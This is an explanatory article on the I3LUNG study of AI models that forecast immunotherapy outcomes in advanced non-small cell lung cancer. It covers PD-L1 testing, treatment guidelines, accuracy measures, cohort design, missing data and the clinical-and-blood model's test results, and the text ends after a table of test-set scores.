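# The I3LUNG study in Nature Medicine: AI prediction of immunotherapy outcomes in advanced lung cancer

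## Immunotherapy for advanced lung cancer and how patients are chosen for it

I3LUNG is a European Union research project that builds AI models to forecast how people with advanced lung cancer will fare on immunotherapy. Its first large results came out in *Nature Medicine* in September 2026. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) used the records of 2,396 patients from six hospitals. They found that a model using nine routine facts about each patient forecast outcomes better than the PD-L1 tumour test doctors now use to choose the treatment. The models performed worse on patients from a hospital whose data had not been used to train them.

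Lung cancer kills about 1.8 million people a year, according to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer* (Chakrabarti, Mansour and colleagues, 2026). About 85% of cases are non-small cell lung cancer (NSCLC). Most patients learn they have the disease only after it has spread. The I3LUNG study defines "advanced" as stages IIIC to IVB, in which the cancer has reached lymph nodes widely within the chest or has spread to other organs. Surgery can rarely cure the disease at these stages, so doctors usually treat it with drugs that reach the whole body. For decades the standard treatment was platinum-based chemotherapy, and patients were expected to survive less than a year.

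### How the drugs work

T cells are immune cells that kill infected or abnormal cells. They carry a receptor called PD-1. When PD-1 binds to the protein PD-L1 on another cell, the T cell slows or stops its attack, which limits the damage an immune response does to healthy tissue. Many tumours also carry PD-L1, which can slow or stop a T cell's attack even after the T cell has recognised the cancer.

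Immunotherapy for advanced lung cancer means antibodies that stop PD-1 from binding to PD-L1. Pembrolizumab, nivolumab and cemiplimab attach to PD-1, while atezolizumab and durvalumab attach to PD-L1. Ipilimumab and tremelimumab instead block CTLA-4, a separate brake on T cells that acts earlier, when the cells first become active in the lymph nodes. Doctors call all these drugs immune checkpoint inhibitors.

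Chemotherapy poisons dividing cells directly, whereas checkpoint inhibitors depend on T cells that can recognise and reach the tumour. Patients without such T cells gain little from checkpoint inhibitors. Taking the brake off T cells can also cause them to attack healthy organs. The case report *Long-term survival in advanced PD-L1-high squamous cell lung cancer* describes a patient who had to stop immunotherapy because of inflammation of the heart muscle and continued with chemotherapy alone.

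Prelaj and colleagues put the share of patients who benefit long term from immunotherapy at 20–30%. In *Transformer-based AI approach to unravel long-term, time-dependent prognostic complexity*, Cortellini, Santo and colleagues (2025) followed 1,050 patients with high PD-L1 who had started on pembrolizumab alone, at 61 institutions in 14 countries. Nearly a third were alive five years later. The paper gives a figure of about 20% for advanced NSCLC more broadly.

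Unlike a registry of this kind, the KEYNOTE-024 trial had a comparison group. It randomly assigned 305 patients with high PD-L1 to pembrolizumab or chemotherapy. After five years, 32% of the pembrolizumab group and 16% of the chemotherapy group were alive, according to *Non-oncogene-addicted metastatic non-small-cell lung cancer*, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) guideline by Hendriks, Kerr and colleagues (2023). The drug roughly doubled five-year survival, but about two thirds of the patients who received it still died within that time. Prelaj and colleagues cite figures showing that tumours resist treatment from the start in 5–20% of patients and develop resistance later in 60–85%.

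### The PD-L1 test

Prelaj and colleagues describe PD-L1 as the only marker clinically approved for choosing these drugs in NSCLC. To test for it, a laboratory cuts a thin slice from a tumour sample and applies an antibody that sticks to PD-L1, along with a stain that makes the antibody visible. A pathologist then estimates the percentage of tumour cells with stained membranes. ESMO asks for at least 100 assessable tumour cells and for results to be reported in at least three bands: below 1%, 1–49%, and 50% or more.

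The 50% PD-L1 threshold comes from trials such as KEYNOTE-024, which enrolled only patients with scores of at least 50%. A later trial, KEYNOTE-042, also included patients with lower scores. Pembrolizumab alone improved survival over chemotherapy in patients with high PD-L1, but there was no significant gain in those with scores between 1% and 49%. Hendriks and colleagues therefore advise against immunotherapy alone below 50%, although the US Food and Drug Administration has approved pembrolizumab alone from 1% upwards. Results have been mixed even in patients with high PD-L1, for whom nivolumab did not improve survival over chemotherapy in the CheckMate-026 trial.

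The score is also fairly noisy. Laboratories use several staining antibodies, and two of the five that ESMO lists give results that differ significantly from the other three. *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* notes that pathologists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings of the same slide. A patient who scores 45% in one laboratory might score 55% in another, which would put them in a different treatment band.

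### Choosing a treatment

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) has a "living" guideline, which a standing panel updates as trial results are published. *Therapy for Stage IV Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Without Driver Alterations* (Reuss, Bazhenova and colleagues, 2026) is the February 2026 version. A driver alteration is a change in a single gene, such as EGFR or ALK, that by itself makes the tumour grow. Patients who have one often get a drug that targets that gene instead, so gene testing comes first. For other patients in reasonable general health, the panel recommends a first treatment according to their PD-L1 band. The table condenses the pocket edition from Guideline Central, a publisher of clinical summaries.

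| PD-L1 on tumour cells | Main first treatment | Strength of the advice | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | One checkpoint inhibitor alone: pembrolizumab, cemiplimab or atezolizumab | Strong, on high-quality evidence | Immunotherapy with chemotherapy, or two checkpoint inhibitors, in select cases |
| 1–49% | Pembrolizumab or cemiplimab with platinum chemotherapy | Strong, on moderate evidence | Pembrolizumab alone for patients who cannot have or do not want the combination |
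| Below 1%, or unknown | Immunotherapy with chemotherapy, or two checkpoint inhibitors with or without it | Conditional, on moderate evidence | None ranked above the rest |

Patients who cannot have immunotherapy get two-drug platinum chemotherapy if they are fit enough. In June 2026, ASCO added chemotherapy combined with retifanlimab, another PD-1 antibody, to its treatment options, according to Guideline Central's *Jun 2026 ASCO NSCLC guideline spotlight* (2026).

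The ASCO panel also warns doctors not to choose treatment by PD-L1 staining alone, although its own recommendations are grouped by PD-L1 band. In practice, the PD-L1 band narrows the options, and doctor and patient then weigh efficacy, side effects, access and cost. Cost can decide the choice, as it did for the patient with the heart inflammation. That patient had a PD-L1 score of 60% and qualified for pembrolizumab alone, but insurance did not cover it, so the patient took a different drug with chemotherapy.

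Treatment is probably hardest to choose for patients with PD-L1 of 50% or higher, who can receive immunotherapy alone or with chemotherapy. In 2023 Hendriks and colleagues knew of no trial that had compared the two options directly, and of no validated marker that shows which patients need which. Two-year survival looked similar in separate trials of each. They thought it reasonable to add chemotherapy for people who had never smoked, in whom immunotherapy alone works less well, and for people whose cancer was progressing so fast that they might never get a second treatment. For most others they leaned towards immunotherapy alone.

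Patients with a PD-L1 score below 1% can still benefit from immunotherapy. The KEYNOTE-189 trial added either pembrolizumab or a placebo to chemotherapy in 616 patients. Median survival was 22.0 months with pembrolizumab and 10.6 months without it, and patients in every PD-L1 band benefited.

A sufficiently accurate forecast could spare some patients with high PD-L1 chemotherapy they do not need. It could also identify patients who are likely to die within months on standard treatment and might do better in a trial or with care aimed at comfort.

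### Recording what happened to the patient

To judge a forecast, someone has to write down what happened. For tumour response, oncologists use a shared rulebook, the Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours (RECIST). A radiologist picks out measurable tumours on the first scan, adds up their diameters, and repeats the sum on later scans. There are four possible results:

- Complete response: all the tumours have disappeared.
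- Partial response: the sum has fallen by at least 30% from the start.
- Progressive disease: the sum has risen by at least 20% (and at least 5 millimetres) from its lowest point, or a new tumour has appeared.
- Stable disease: anything in between.

If the tumour diameters add up to 100 millimetres at the start, a fall to 70 is a partial response. If the sum then rises to 84, the patient has progressive disease, even though the total is still smaller than at the start, because RECIST measures growth from the lowest point. During immunotherapy, immune cells moving into a tumour can also make it look bigger on a scan for a while. Researchers have adapted RECIST to account for this, but in 2023 ESMO still advised using the standard version because nobody had validated the adapted ones.

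Studies usually reduce the four results to a yes-or-no outcome, but they differ in where they draw the line. "Objective response" counts only complete and partial responses, while "disease control" also counts stable disease. Prelaj and colleagues use disease control as their main response outcome, so a patient whose tumour stops growing but doesn't shrink is a "responder" in I3LUNG and a non-responder in much of the literature on PD-L1. Accuracy figures for the two outcomes are therefore not interchangeable.

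The other main outcome is overall survival, the time from the start of treatment to death from any cause. Measuring it doesn't require interpreting scans, and it is what most patients care about. However, it takes years to collect and also reflects the effects of any later treatments. Records of patients still alive at last contact are called censored, because the researchers know only that these patients lived at least that long.

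### Scoring a forecast

A prediction model typically estimates each patient's chance of a good outcome as a number between 0 and 1. Here are six invented patients.

| Patient | Model's score | Responded? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | No |
| C | 0.6 | Yes |
| D | 0.4 | Yes |
| E | 0.3 | No |
| F | 0.1 | No |

To turn scores into decisions one needs a cut-off. At 0.5 the model labels A, B and C as responders. Sensitivity is the share of true responders who get that label:

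sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

There are three true responders, A, C and D. The model catches A and C and misses D, so sensitivity is 2/3, or 0.67. Specificity is the share of true non-responders whom the model correctly labels as such:

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

Of the non-responders B, E and F, the model correctly classifies E and F but not B, so specificity is also 0.67. Because of the model's errors, D might miss out on a drug that would have worked, and B would lose time on a drug that doesn't help and might cause harm.

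If the cut-off drops to 0.35, the model also identifies D, so sensitivity rises to 1.0, while specificity stays at 0.67 in this example. At 0.8, only A gets the label, so specificity rises to 1.0 and sensitivity falls to 0.33. Because the same model gives different results at different cut-offs, a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values is a poor way to compare two models.

The AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly picked responder has a higher score than a randomly picked non-responder. Three responders and three non-responders make nine pairs. A scores higher than all three non-responders, while C and D each score higher than E and F but not B. That gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 correct pairs out of 9, an AUC of 0.78. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC stands for "area under the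 curve" because it equals the area under a plot of sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off.

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Dividing all six scores by ten would leave it at 0.78, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the model would then classify no one as a responder. This can matter a good deal when a model is used at a new hospital, where it may still rank patients sensibly but give scores that are all too high or too low.

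The C-index applies the same idea to survival times. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the better forecast lived longer. A pair is comparable if it is known which patient lived longer, and censoring can leave this unknown. Suppose B died at 8 months. If A was still alive at last contact after 30 months, A outlived B and the pair counts. If D was alive at last contact after 5 months, D may have died before or after B, so the pair is excluded.

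All of these are estimates from limited numbers of patients, so researchers report each with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data. With six patients, the range would be very wide.

### How well PD-L1 and the other markers predict

Doctors can consider several cheaper or older signals alongside PD-L1, most of which also appear in the I3LUNG model or its comparisons.

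Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group (ECOG) performance status is a doctor's rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. A patient rated 0 is fully active. A patient rated 1 cannot do strenuous work but is otherwise up and about, and one rated 2 can look after themselves but cannot work. A patient rated 3 spends more than half the day in a bed or chair, and one rated 4 spends all day there. The main trials of immunotherapy with chemotherapy enrolled only patients rated 0 or 1, so there is less evidence for frailer patients. In the pembrolizumab registry of Cortellini and colleagues, about 15% of patients were rated 2 or worse, and a poor rating was among the strongest predictors of death in the early months.

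The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio (NLR) is calculated from a routine blood count. Neutrophils are white blood cells whose numbers rise with inflammation, and lymphocytes are white blood cells that include T cells, so a high ratio suggests a worse outlook. Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells into the blood, and its level tends to be high when a patient has a lot of fast-growing tumour.

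The Lung Immune Prognostic Index (LIPI), which Mezquita and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines the two signals. A patient gets one point for having more than three times as many neutrophils as all other white cells combined, and one point for an LDH level above the laboratory's normal limit. Zero points means a good outlook, one an intermediate outlook and two a poor one. For example, a patient with 9.0 billion white cells per litre, of which 7.2 billion are neutrophils, has a ratio of 7.2 to 1.8, or 4, and gets one point. If the patient's LDH is normal, they are in the intermediate group.

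Tumour mutational burden (TMB) is the number of mutations in the tumour's DNA, usually given per million letters. More mutations should produce more abnormal proteins for T cells to recognise. The CheckMate-227 trial found better outcomes with two checkpoint inhibitors in patients with high TMB, but later studies have not consistently confirmed this, and laboratories do not measure TMB in a standard way. ESMO did not adopt TMB in 2023.

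*Comparative predictive value of immunotherapy biomarkers* (Tuerhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, pooled 194 studies with 54,634 patients across many cancers and analysed NSCLC separately. The outcome was objective response.

| Marker | NSCLC studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD-L1, cut-off 1% | 27 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| PD-L1, cut-off 50% | 21 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
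| TMB | 14 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| NLR | 9 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LIPI | 5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| LDH | 3 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

An AUC of 0.66 is only slightly better than guessing, so PD-L1 shifts the odds of response but doesn't cleanly separate responders from non-responders. In a group of 100 patients of whom 30 would respond, a sensitivity of 0.47 at the 50% cut-off means that about 14 of the 30 responders score high. A specificity of 0.75 means that about 17 or 18 of the 70 non-responders score high too. About 45% of the roughly 32 patients with high PD-L1 therefore respond, compared with about 23% of those below the cut-off. These figures fit the response rates that Chakrabarti and colleagues report from practice, which are 40–50% among patients with high PD-L1 and 15–20% among patients with none.

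Results differed greatly between the pooled studies. Among the NSCLC studies, about 86% of the variation in sensitivity was beyond what chance would explain. Across all cancers, the type of treatment accounted for about a third of the variation in sensitivity at the 50% cut-off. Tuerhong and colleagues also found signs of publication bias at that cut-off, so the true figures may be lower. Their AUC comes from a curve fitted across studies, so it is only roughly comparable with the AUC of a single model in a single group of patients. The LDH row is based on three studies and is weak evidence. This comparison may also underrate the blood markers, because they reflect how ill a patient is, which is probably more related to survival than to whether a tumour shrinks.

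PD-L1 and TMB can perform even worse in single cohorts. In *Context-dependent value of HLA class I diversity*, a study of patients with advanced NSCLC on checkpoint inhibitors, PD-L1 predicted objective response with an AUC of 0.51, about the level of chance, and TMB reached 0.64. Neither result was statistically significant.

Measurement noise explains some of this, but the larger reason is biological. Chakrabarti and Lee (2026), in *Advances in Multi-Modal Biomarkers for Immunotherapy Response in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, point out that PD-L1 reflects one part of the interaction between tumour and immune system. It doesn't show whether T cells have entered the tumour, what state they are in, or whether nearby cells are suppressing them. PD-L1 also varies within a tumour, and a biopsy samples one small part, often months before the treatment succeeds or fails.

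Markers closer to that biology did better in the NSCLC analysis by Tuerhong and colleagues. The count of killer T cells inside the tumour had an AUC of 0.78 and tumour DNA in the blood had 0.75, though these figures come from three and seven studies respectively. Doctors do not routinely use either marker to choose a first treatment. Chakrabarti and Lee describe blood tests for tumour DNA as mostly investigational in lung cancer immunotherapy, with no agreed thresholds and results that depend on the laboratory method used.

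## The hospitals, patients, data and outcomes of the study

Prelaj, Trovò and colleagues (2023) argued in *The EU-funded I3LUNG Project* that no single marker, including PD-L1, was likely to predict outcomes accurately, because the tumour, the immune system and the patient's body and behaviour all affect one another. They therefore proposed that I3LUNG train AI models on many kinds of data together.

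The project began in June 2022 with a budget of €10 million and a term of five years. Its 16 partners include six hospitals, several universities, a software company and the patients' organisation Lung Cancer Europe, according to a press release from the Politecnico di Milano, Mynewsdesk's *Launch of I3LUNG*. The Istituto Nazionale dei Tumori, a cancer institute in Milan, leads the group. The EU's record of the grant, CORDIS's *AI-based platform to assist in lung cancer immunotherapy*, lists Horizon Europe as the funding programme, though some partners name the earlier Horizon 2020 programme.

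### What the project set out to build

The original plan had two stages. In the first, researchers would train a model on the records of about 2,000 patients whom the hospitals had already treated. In the second, they would recruit about 200 new patients and collect much more biological detail from each, including tumour genetics, immune measurements and gut bacteria, as UChicago Medicine's *New I3LUNG project to fund AI tools for improving treatment and outcomes* describes. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *I3LUNG*, a copy of the project's entry in the US trial registry, the first model would go into an early version of a tool for doctors. A second model, built with the new patients' data, would go into the final version, which the partners want to develop as a medical device. The second stage is still running, and its target is now more than 2,000 patients.

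The partners are also building a set of tools for researchers and a decision aid through which patients learn about their options and say what they want from treatment, according to CORDIS's report on the project's first 18 months, *Integrative science, Intelligent data platform for Individualized LUNG cancer care with Immunotherapy*. The *Nature Medicine* study covers only the models for doctors and the patients from the first stage.

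*Nature Medicine* published the study on 13 September 2026. Its first author, Arsela Prelaj, coordinates the project from Milan, and its senior author, Marina Garassino, leads the Chicago part. UChicago Medicine's announcement the next day, *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026), gives the study a different title: "Clinical Validation of a Multimodal AI Tool to Support Immunotherapy Decisions in NSCLC". "Multimodal" means that a model combines several kinds of data, such as blood tests and scans. The journal's title refers to the "clinical usability" of a decision support tool and the "evaluation" of multimodal models. This is more accurate, because the doctors who tried the tool used a version without scans or slides, and none of them used it to treat a patient. I3LUNG is also an observational study, meaning that the researchers did not assign patients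 to treatments, although UChicago Medicine calls it a trial.

### From 2,396 patients to three data sets

The six hospitals are the Istituto Nazionale dei Tumori, the LungenClinic Grosshansdorf in Germany, Metropolitan Hospital in Greece, the Vall d'Hebron Institute of Oncology (VHIO) in Barcelona, Shaare Zedek Medical Center in Jerusalem and the University of Chicago. By 15 January 2025 they had enrolled 2,396 adults who had received immunotherapy, alone or with chemotherapy, between September 2012 and October 2023. The researchers included only patients with baseline data and a known outcome. Regulators first approved a checkpoint inhibitor for lung cancer in 2015, so the earliest patients were probably treated in drug trials.

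Prelaj and colleagues sorted the patients into three cohorts:

- C1: patients with stage III cancer who had chemotherapy and radiotherapy intended to cure them, followed by immunotherapy as maintenance.
- C2: 1,437 patients with stage IV cancer who received immunotherapy as their first treatment for metastatic disease.
- C3: 638 patients with stage IV cancer who received immunotherapy only after at least one other treatment.

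The main analysis leaves out C1 and combines C2 and C3, a total of 2,075 patients, to provide more training data. But the patients in the two cohorts were at different points in their illness. Those in C3 had already had one course of treatment, and their cancer had usually grown despite it. Doctors now give immunotherapy first to most patients without a driver alteration, so C2 is closer to the people a future tool would serve. The researchers also trained separate models on C2 alone.

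The researchers kept all 251 Chicago patients in the main analysis out of training, as an external set. They divided the 1,824 patients from the other five hospitals into a training set of 1,550 (85%) and a test set of 274 (15%). In the training set, the median age was 68, about 65% of patients were men, and 58% had immunotherapy without chemotherapy. Median survival from the start of immunotherapy was 12.4 months in the training set and 12.5 months in the test set.

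The researchers used cross-validation within the training set, training a model on four hospitals, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until each hospital had been left out once. This gives some idea of how well a model performs at an unfamiliar hospital. However, they also used the cross-validation scores to tune the models and pick the best ones, and the best of many scores tends to be high partly by luck.

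The test set doesn't have this problem, because its patients played no part in training or tuning. It can therefore show whether a model has memorised peculiarities of the training patients. But the test patients come from the same five hospitals, so they can't reveal whether the model depends on local practices, such as how doctors there rate performance status. Only the Chicago patients allow a full test of that, and they come from a single hospital where patients lived much longer. Prelaj and colleagues treat the test and external results as their main evidence on whether the models generalise.

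### How the data thin out

The study used four kinds of data, and few patients had all of them.

| Kind of data | Patients with it | Share of the 2,396 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical and blood data | 2,396 | 100% |
| Gene tests | 1,723 | 72% |
| CT scans | 1,705 | 71% |
| Tissue slides | 936 | 39% |

Of the 2,075 patients in the main analysis, 400 had clinical and blood data, a CT scan and a slide. Only 339 (16%) also had gene tests. These patients are split among the training, test and external sets, so very few are available to test a model that needs all four kinds of data.

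Such gaps are common. *A Contrastive Variational AutoEncoder for NSCLC Survival Prediction with Missing Modalities* (2026), from I3LUNG partner Aalborg University, describes entire types of data as missing for a significant fraction of patients in real clinical datasets. Hospitals collect data to treat patients, so a scan or biopsy from years ago may be at another clinic or unsuitable for computer analysis.

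The counts in the table overstate the usable data. Prelaj and colleagues rejected CT scans with problems such as missing technical details, distorted images or slices that were too thick, and they report using 896 scans. About 15% of these were not taken at the start of immunotherapy, and in 23 patients the scan came after treatment had begun. A scan taken during treatment could already show the drug's effect, which a model is supposed to predict. The researchers reran their models without the mistimed scans and found that performance stayed stable.

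The researchers report 998 slides from five hospitals, not including Barcelona, but their counts for those five sum to 900. This leaves it unclear whether Barcelona supplied any slides.

Every patient has a record of clinical and blood data, but many records have missing values. The clinical-and-blood model uses nine variables: sex, ECOG performance status, smoking, PD-L1, metastases in bone, liver and brain, and the blood measures NLR and LDH. Only 141 of the 274 test patients had both NLR and LDH values.

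The next table gives the share of patients with no recorded value for some variables. KRAS and STK11 are genes often mutated in lung cancer.

| Variable | Missing in the training set | Missing in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| ECOG performance status | 10% | 1% |
| Smoking | 9% | 0% |
| PD-L1 | 20% | 12% |
| EGFR | 22% | 9% |
| KRAS | 58% | 12% |
| STK11 | 75% | 12% |

Chicago's records were far more complete than those of the training hospitals, with the largest gap in genetic data. The researchers combined EGFR, ALK, RET and ROS1 into one "driver" variable and counted it as known if a laboratory had tested at least one of the four. Many of the 1,723 patients with gene tests therefore have results for only some of the genes in the study. A model trained on these data learns from few patients with a known STK11 result.

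The researchers imputed missing clinical and blood values, meaning they estimated them from the values that were present. Their software starts with a simple guess for every missing value, then predicts each variable from the others and repeats this step as the guesses improve. For example, a patient with no LDH result but with liver metastases and a high NLR would probably get a fairly high LDH estimate.

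Imputation keeps every patient in the analysis, but it assumes that a missing value would have been similar to those of comparable patients, which may be wrong. If doctors at one hospital ordered LDH tests mainly for patients who seemed very ill, the patients without a result would be healthier than the imputed values suggest. An imputed value also gives a model less information than a real blood test.

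Imputing an entire CT scan is much harder. For one family of models, the researchers excluded patients who lacked any of the required kinds of data, and for another they used a design that can handle missing data. Excluding patients can bias the results if those with complete data differ from the rest, for instance because they were well enough for a biopsy. Prelaj and colleagues checked for this and found no systematic bias, but they list it as a possible problem.

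### The outcomes

The study has four main outcomes. Three are yes-or-no questions, and the fourth is a length of time.

| Outcome | Counts as a good outcome | Counts as a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at 6 months | Survived at least 6 months from the start of immunotherapy | Died within 6 months |
| Alive at 24 months | Survived at least 24 months | Died within 24 months |
| Disease control | Best response was complete, partial or stable | Disease progressed |
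| Overall survival | Measured as time from the start of immunotherapy to death or last contact | |

The 6-month outcome is meant to find patients who do badly on standard treatment, and the 24-month outcome to find those who do well for a long time. The researchers also report two secondary outcomes, objective response and "clinical benefit", which counts stable disease as a success only if the patient went at least six months without progression or death. The share of patients counted as successes depends on the outcome used. In the training set, 56% of patients had disease control, 45% had clinical benefit and 30% had an objective response.

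Some patients were still alive at last contact but had not been followed for long enough to show whether they survived to 6 or 24 months. The researchers used a landmark rule, which excludes these patients from the analysis at any landmark their follow-up did not reach. For example, a patient last known to be alive at 14 months counts as a survivor in the 6-month analysis and is excluded from the 24-month analysis. A patient who died at 14 months is included in both, as alive at 6 months and dead by 24 months.

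The rule ensures that every label is correct, but it removes only living patients. Suppose ten people started immunotherapy 14 months before the researchers last checked their records, and four of them have died. The 24-month analysis keeps the four deaths and drops the six survivors, some of whom would have reached two years. The remaining patients therefore look sicker than the full group treated. A model trained on them may underestimate survival, even if it still ranks patients well.

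The 24-month analysis includes 226 of the 274 test patients and 190 of the 251 in Chicago. The 6-month analysis includes more of them, 259 and 240. The models of overall survival don't have to exclude censored patients.

### What a cohort like this can show

The study is retrospective, meaning that the researchers collected the records after the patients had received treatment. Its data are "real-world", meaning that they come from ordinary care, and its patients are more varied than those in the main drug trials. For example, about 13% of the training set had an ECOG rating of 2 or worse, a group that the main trials of immunotherapy with chemotherapy excluded. With thousands of such records, researchers can test how well a model predicts outcomes for people who get immunotherapy.

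These records alone can't show how much the immunotherapy helped, because every patient in the main analysis received it. A fit patient with no liver metastases will probably live longer than a frail patient with several, whichever drug they get. A model can learn this and forecast survival well without helping to identify who needs immunotherapy. Researchers call a marker "prognostic" if it forecasts how a patient will fare whatever the treatment, and "predictive" if it identifies who gains more from one treatment than from another. To look for a predictive effect, Prelaj and colleagues added several smaller groups of patients on other treatments.

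Comparing treatments within the cohort is also risky, because doctors chose which patients got which treatment. A doctor might add chemotherapy for a patient whose cancer is growing fast. If such patients die sooner, the combination will look worse than immunotherapy alone, even if it extended their lives. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, but doctors often don't record their impression that a patient is getting worse.

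The cohort also included no one who was judged too ill for immunotherapy by their doctors or who chose not to have it. A tool to help decide whether to start immunotherapy would be used for such people too, but the study can't show how accurate the tool's predictions would be for them.

### Access to the data

The researchers have put the data needed to repeat their analyses on Zenodo, a public repository that will keep the files for 20 years. The files contain the clinical, blood and gene data without patients' identities, and the numerical features that software extracted from the CT scans and slides. Peer reviewers had access to the files before publication.

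The original images are not public. Prelaj and colleagues say that more papers are planned through June 2027 and that the full raw data will become available five years after the project officially ends. VHIO (2025) expects the final results by May 2027, so the images probably won't be released until about 2032. Until then, outsiders can retrain the models and check the reported scores, but they can't check how the researchers outlined the tumours or extract different features from the scans.

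## Predicting from clinical and blood data, tested in held-out patients

The clinical-and-blood model is the simplest in the I3LUNG study. Its nine inputs are usually in the notes from a patient's first work-up, and it needs no gene test or computer analysis of scans or slides. The researchers could therefore test it on far more patients than they could any model that requires images.

### From 11,000 features to nine

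The hospitals' electronic forms held more than 11,000 features, or items of information about patients. Prelaj and colleagues separated the features known before the first dose of immunotherapy from those that described the treatment's effects, because a forecast can use only information available beforehand. Two pairs of oncologists independently reviewed the features, and 227 appeared on both pairs' lists. Two senior oncologists, Arsela Prelaj and Marina Garassino, picked the model's nine features from these 227.

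Age and other illnesses were on the list of 227 but not among the nine. The model also has no input for treatment, so it gives the same forecast whether a patient is about to receive immunotherapy alone or with chemotherapy, and whether this is their first treatment or their third. Doctors therefore can't use it to compare a patient's forecasts with and without chemotherapy. The researchers also trained separate models on patients who had immunotherapy alone and on those who also had chemotherapy, but doctors had chosen the treatments, so comparing the two models' forecasts wouldn't reliably show the effect of chemotherapy.

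The two oncologists already knew that several of the nine variables were useful. In *EPSILoN* (2019), Prelaj, Ferrara, Garassino and colleagues tested a score that counts how many of five bad signs a patient has. It uses performance status, smoking, liver metastases, LDH and NLR, all of which are in the I3LUNG model. They had built the score on 154 patients from one hospital and tested it on 193 others, treated at the Milan cancer institute between 2013 and 2019. Some of the Milan patients are probably also in I3LUNG. If any are in its test set, the choice of variables wasn't completely blind to the test patients. Any resulting bias is probably small, since many other studies had linked the same signs to survival.

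Letting experts pick the variables has some advantages over leaving it to software. *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?*, a guide to evaluating medical prediction models, warns that models that rely heavily on automatic selection tend to fit the study's own patients and fail on new ones. As a check, Prelaj and colleagues tried automatic selection with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and drops many variables by shrinking their coefficients to zero. Starting from all 227 features, LASSO gave results that did not differ significantly from those obtained with the nine the experts chose. The other 218 features seem to add little that these methods can use, and collecting them would be far more work for a doctor.

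### From nine values to a forecast

The researchers imputed the missing values, then trained logistic regression and random forest models for each yes-or-no outcome. They kept whichever type had the higher AUC in cross-validation.

Logistic regression multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

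The x's are the patient's nine values, the b's are the coefficients, and e is about 2.718. The conversion keeps the probability between 0 and 1, and a sum of zero gives 0.5. During training, the software searches for the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most likely.

This example uses an invented patient, a man who used to smoke, with a performance status of 1, a PD-L1 score of 60%, bone metastases, an NLR of 4 and normal LDH. The coefficients below are illustrative, not from the study. The outcome is survival to 24 months, so a negative number means a worse outlook.

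| Input | Patient's value | Illustrative coefficient | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (b₀) | | | +0.9 |
| Male | Yes | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Performance status 1 or worse | Yes | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Current or former smoker | Yes | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| PD-L1 of 50% or more | Yes | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Bone metastases | Yes | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Liver metastases | No | −0.7 | 0 |
| Brain metastases | No | −0.3 | 0 |
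| NLR | 4 | −0.1 per unit | −0.4 |
| LDH above normal | No | −0.4 | 0 |
| **Sum (z)** | | | **−0.1** |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.1), or about 0.48. Liver metastases would lower z to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31. Without the bone metastases, z would be 0.4 and the probability 0.60.

Prelaj and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 throughout, so the model would label this patient as unlikely to reach 24 months. A man with the same values but an NLR of 2 would have a probability of 0.52 and get the opposite label. A doctor would learn more from the two probabilities, which are nearly equal, than from the labels.

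In logistic regression, each variable has the same effect on z whatever the values of the others. A random forest does not make this assumption. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients using a series of questions such as "Is the NLR above 5?" and "Are there liver metastases?" Each tree learns from a different random sample of the training patients, and the forest averages their predictions. It could learn, for instance, that high LDH matters more in patients with liver metastases.

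For survival time the researchers used a Cox model, which predicts the hazard, the rate at which patients who are still alive die at a given moment:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉)

The baseline hazard, h₀(t), can rise and fall over time and is the same for everyone. The second factor raises or lowers it for each patient. If the coefficient for liver metastases were 0.7, having them would multiply the hazard by e^0.7, or about 2, at every point in time. The coefficients have the opposite signs from those in the table because a higher hazard means shorter survival.

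The Cox model can be fitted using data from censored patients. Each time someone in the training set dies, the software compares that person with everyone still under observation. A censored patient whose last contact was at 14 months is included in every comparison up to that time, but not in later ones. If three patients are left, with relative hazards of 2, 1 and 1, and the one with a hazard of 2 dies, that patient's probability of being the next to die was 2 / (2 + 1 + 1), or 0.5, under the model. The software chooses the coefficients that maximize the product of these probabilities over all deaths.

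A Cox model of this kind assumes that each variable's effect stays constant over time. This is a simplification. The effect of poor performance status, for example, may fade after the early months. Prelaj and colleagues also tried two methods without this assumption, a random survival forest and gradient boosting. They found no difference in performance and reported the Cox results.

### Scores in the test set

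The table gives the AUC for each yes-or-no outcome in the test set, with 95% confidence intervals. The deep-learning model is a neural network given the same clinical and blood data.

| Outcome | Test patients | Logistic regression or random forest | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at 24 months | 226 | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 0.73 (0.66–0.80) |
| Alive at 6 months | 259 | 0.69 (0.62–0.76) | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) |
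| Disease control | 273 | 0.71 (0.65–0.77) | 0.70 (0.64–0.76) |

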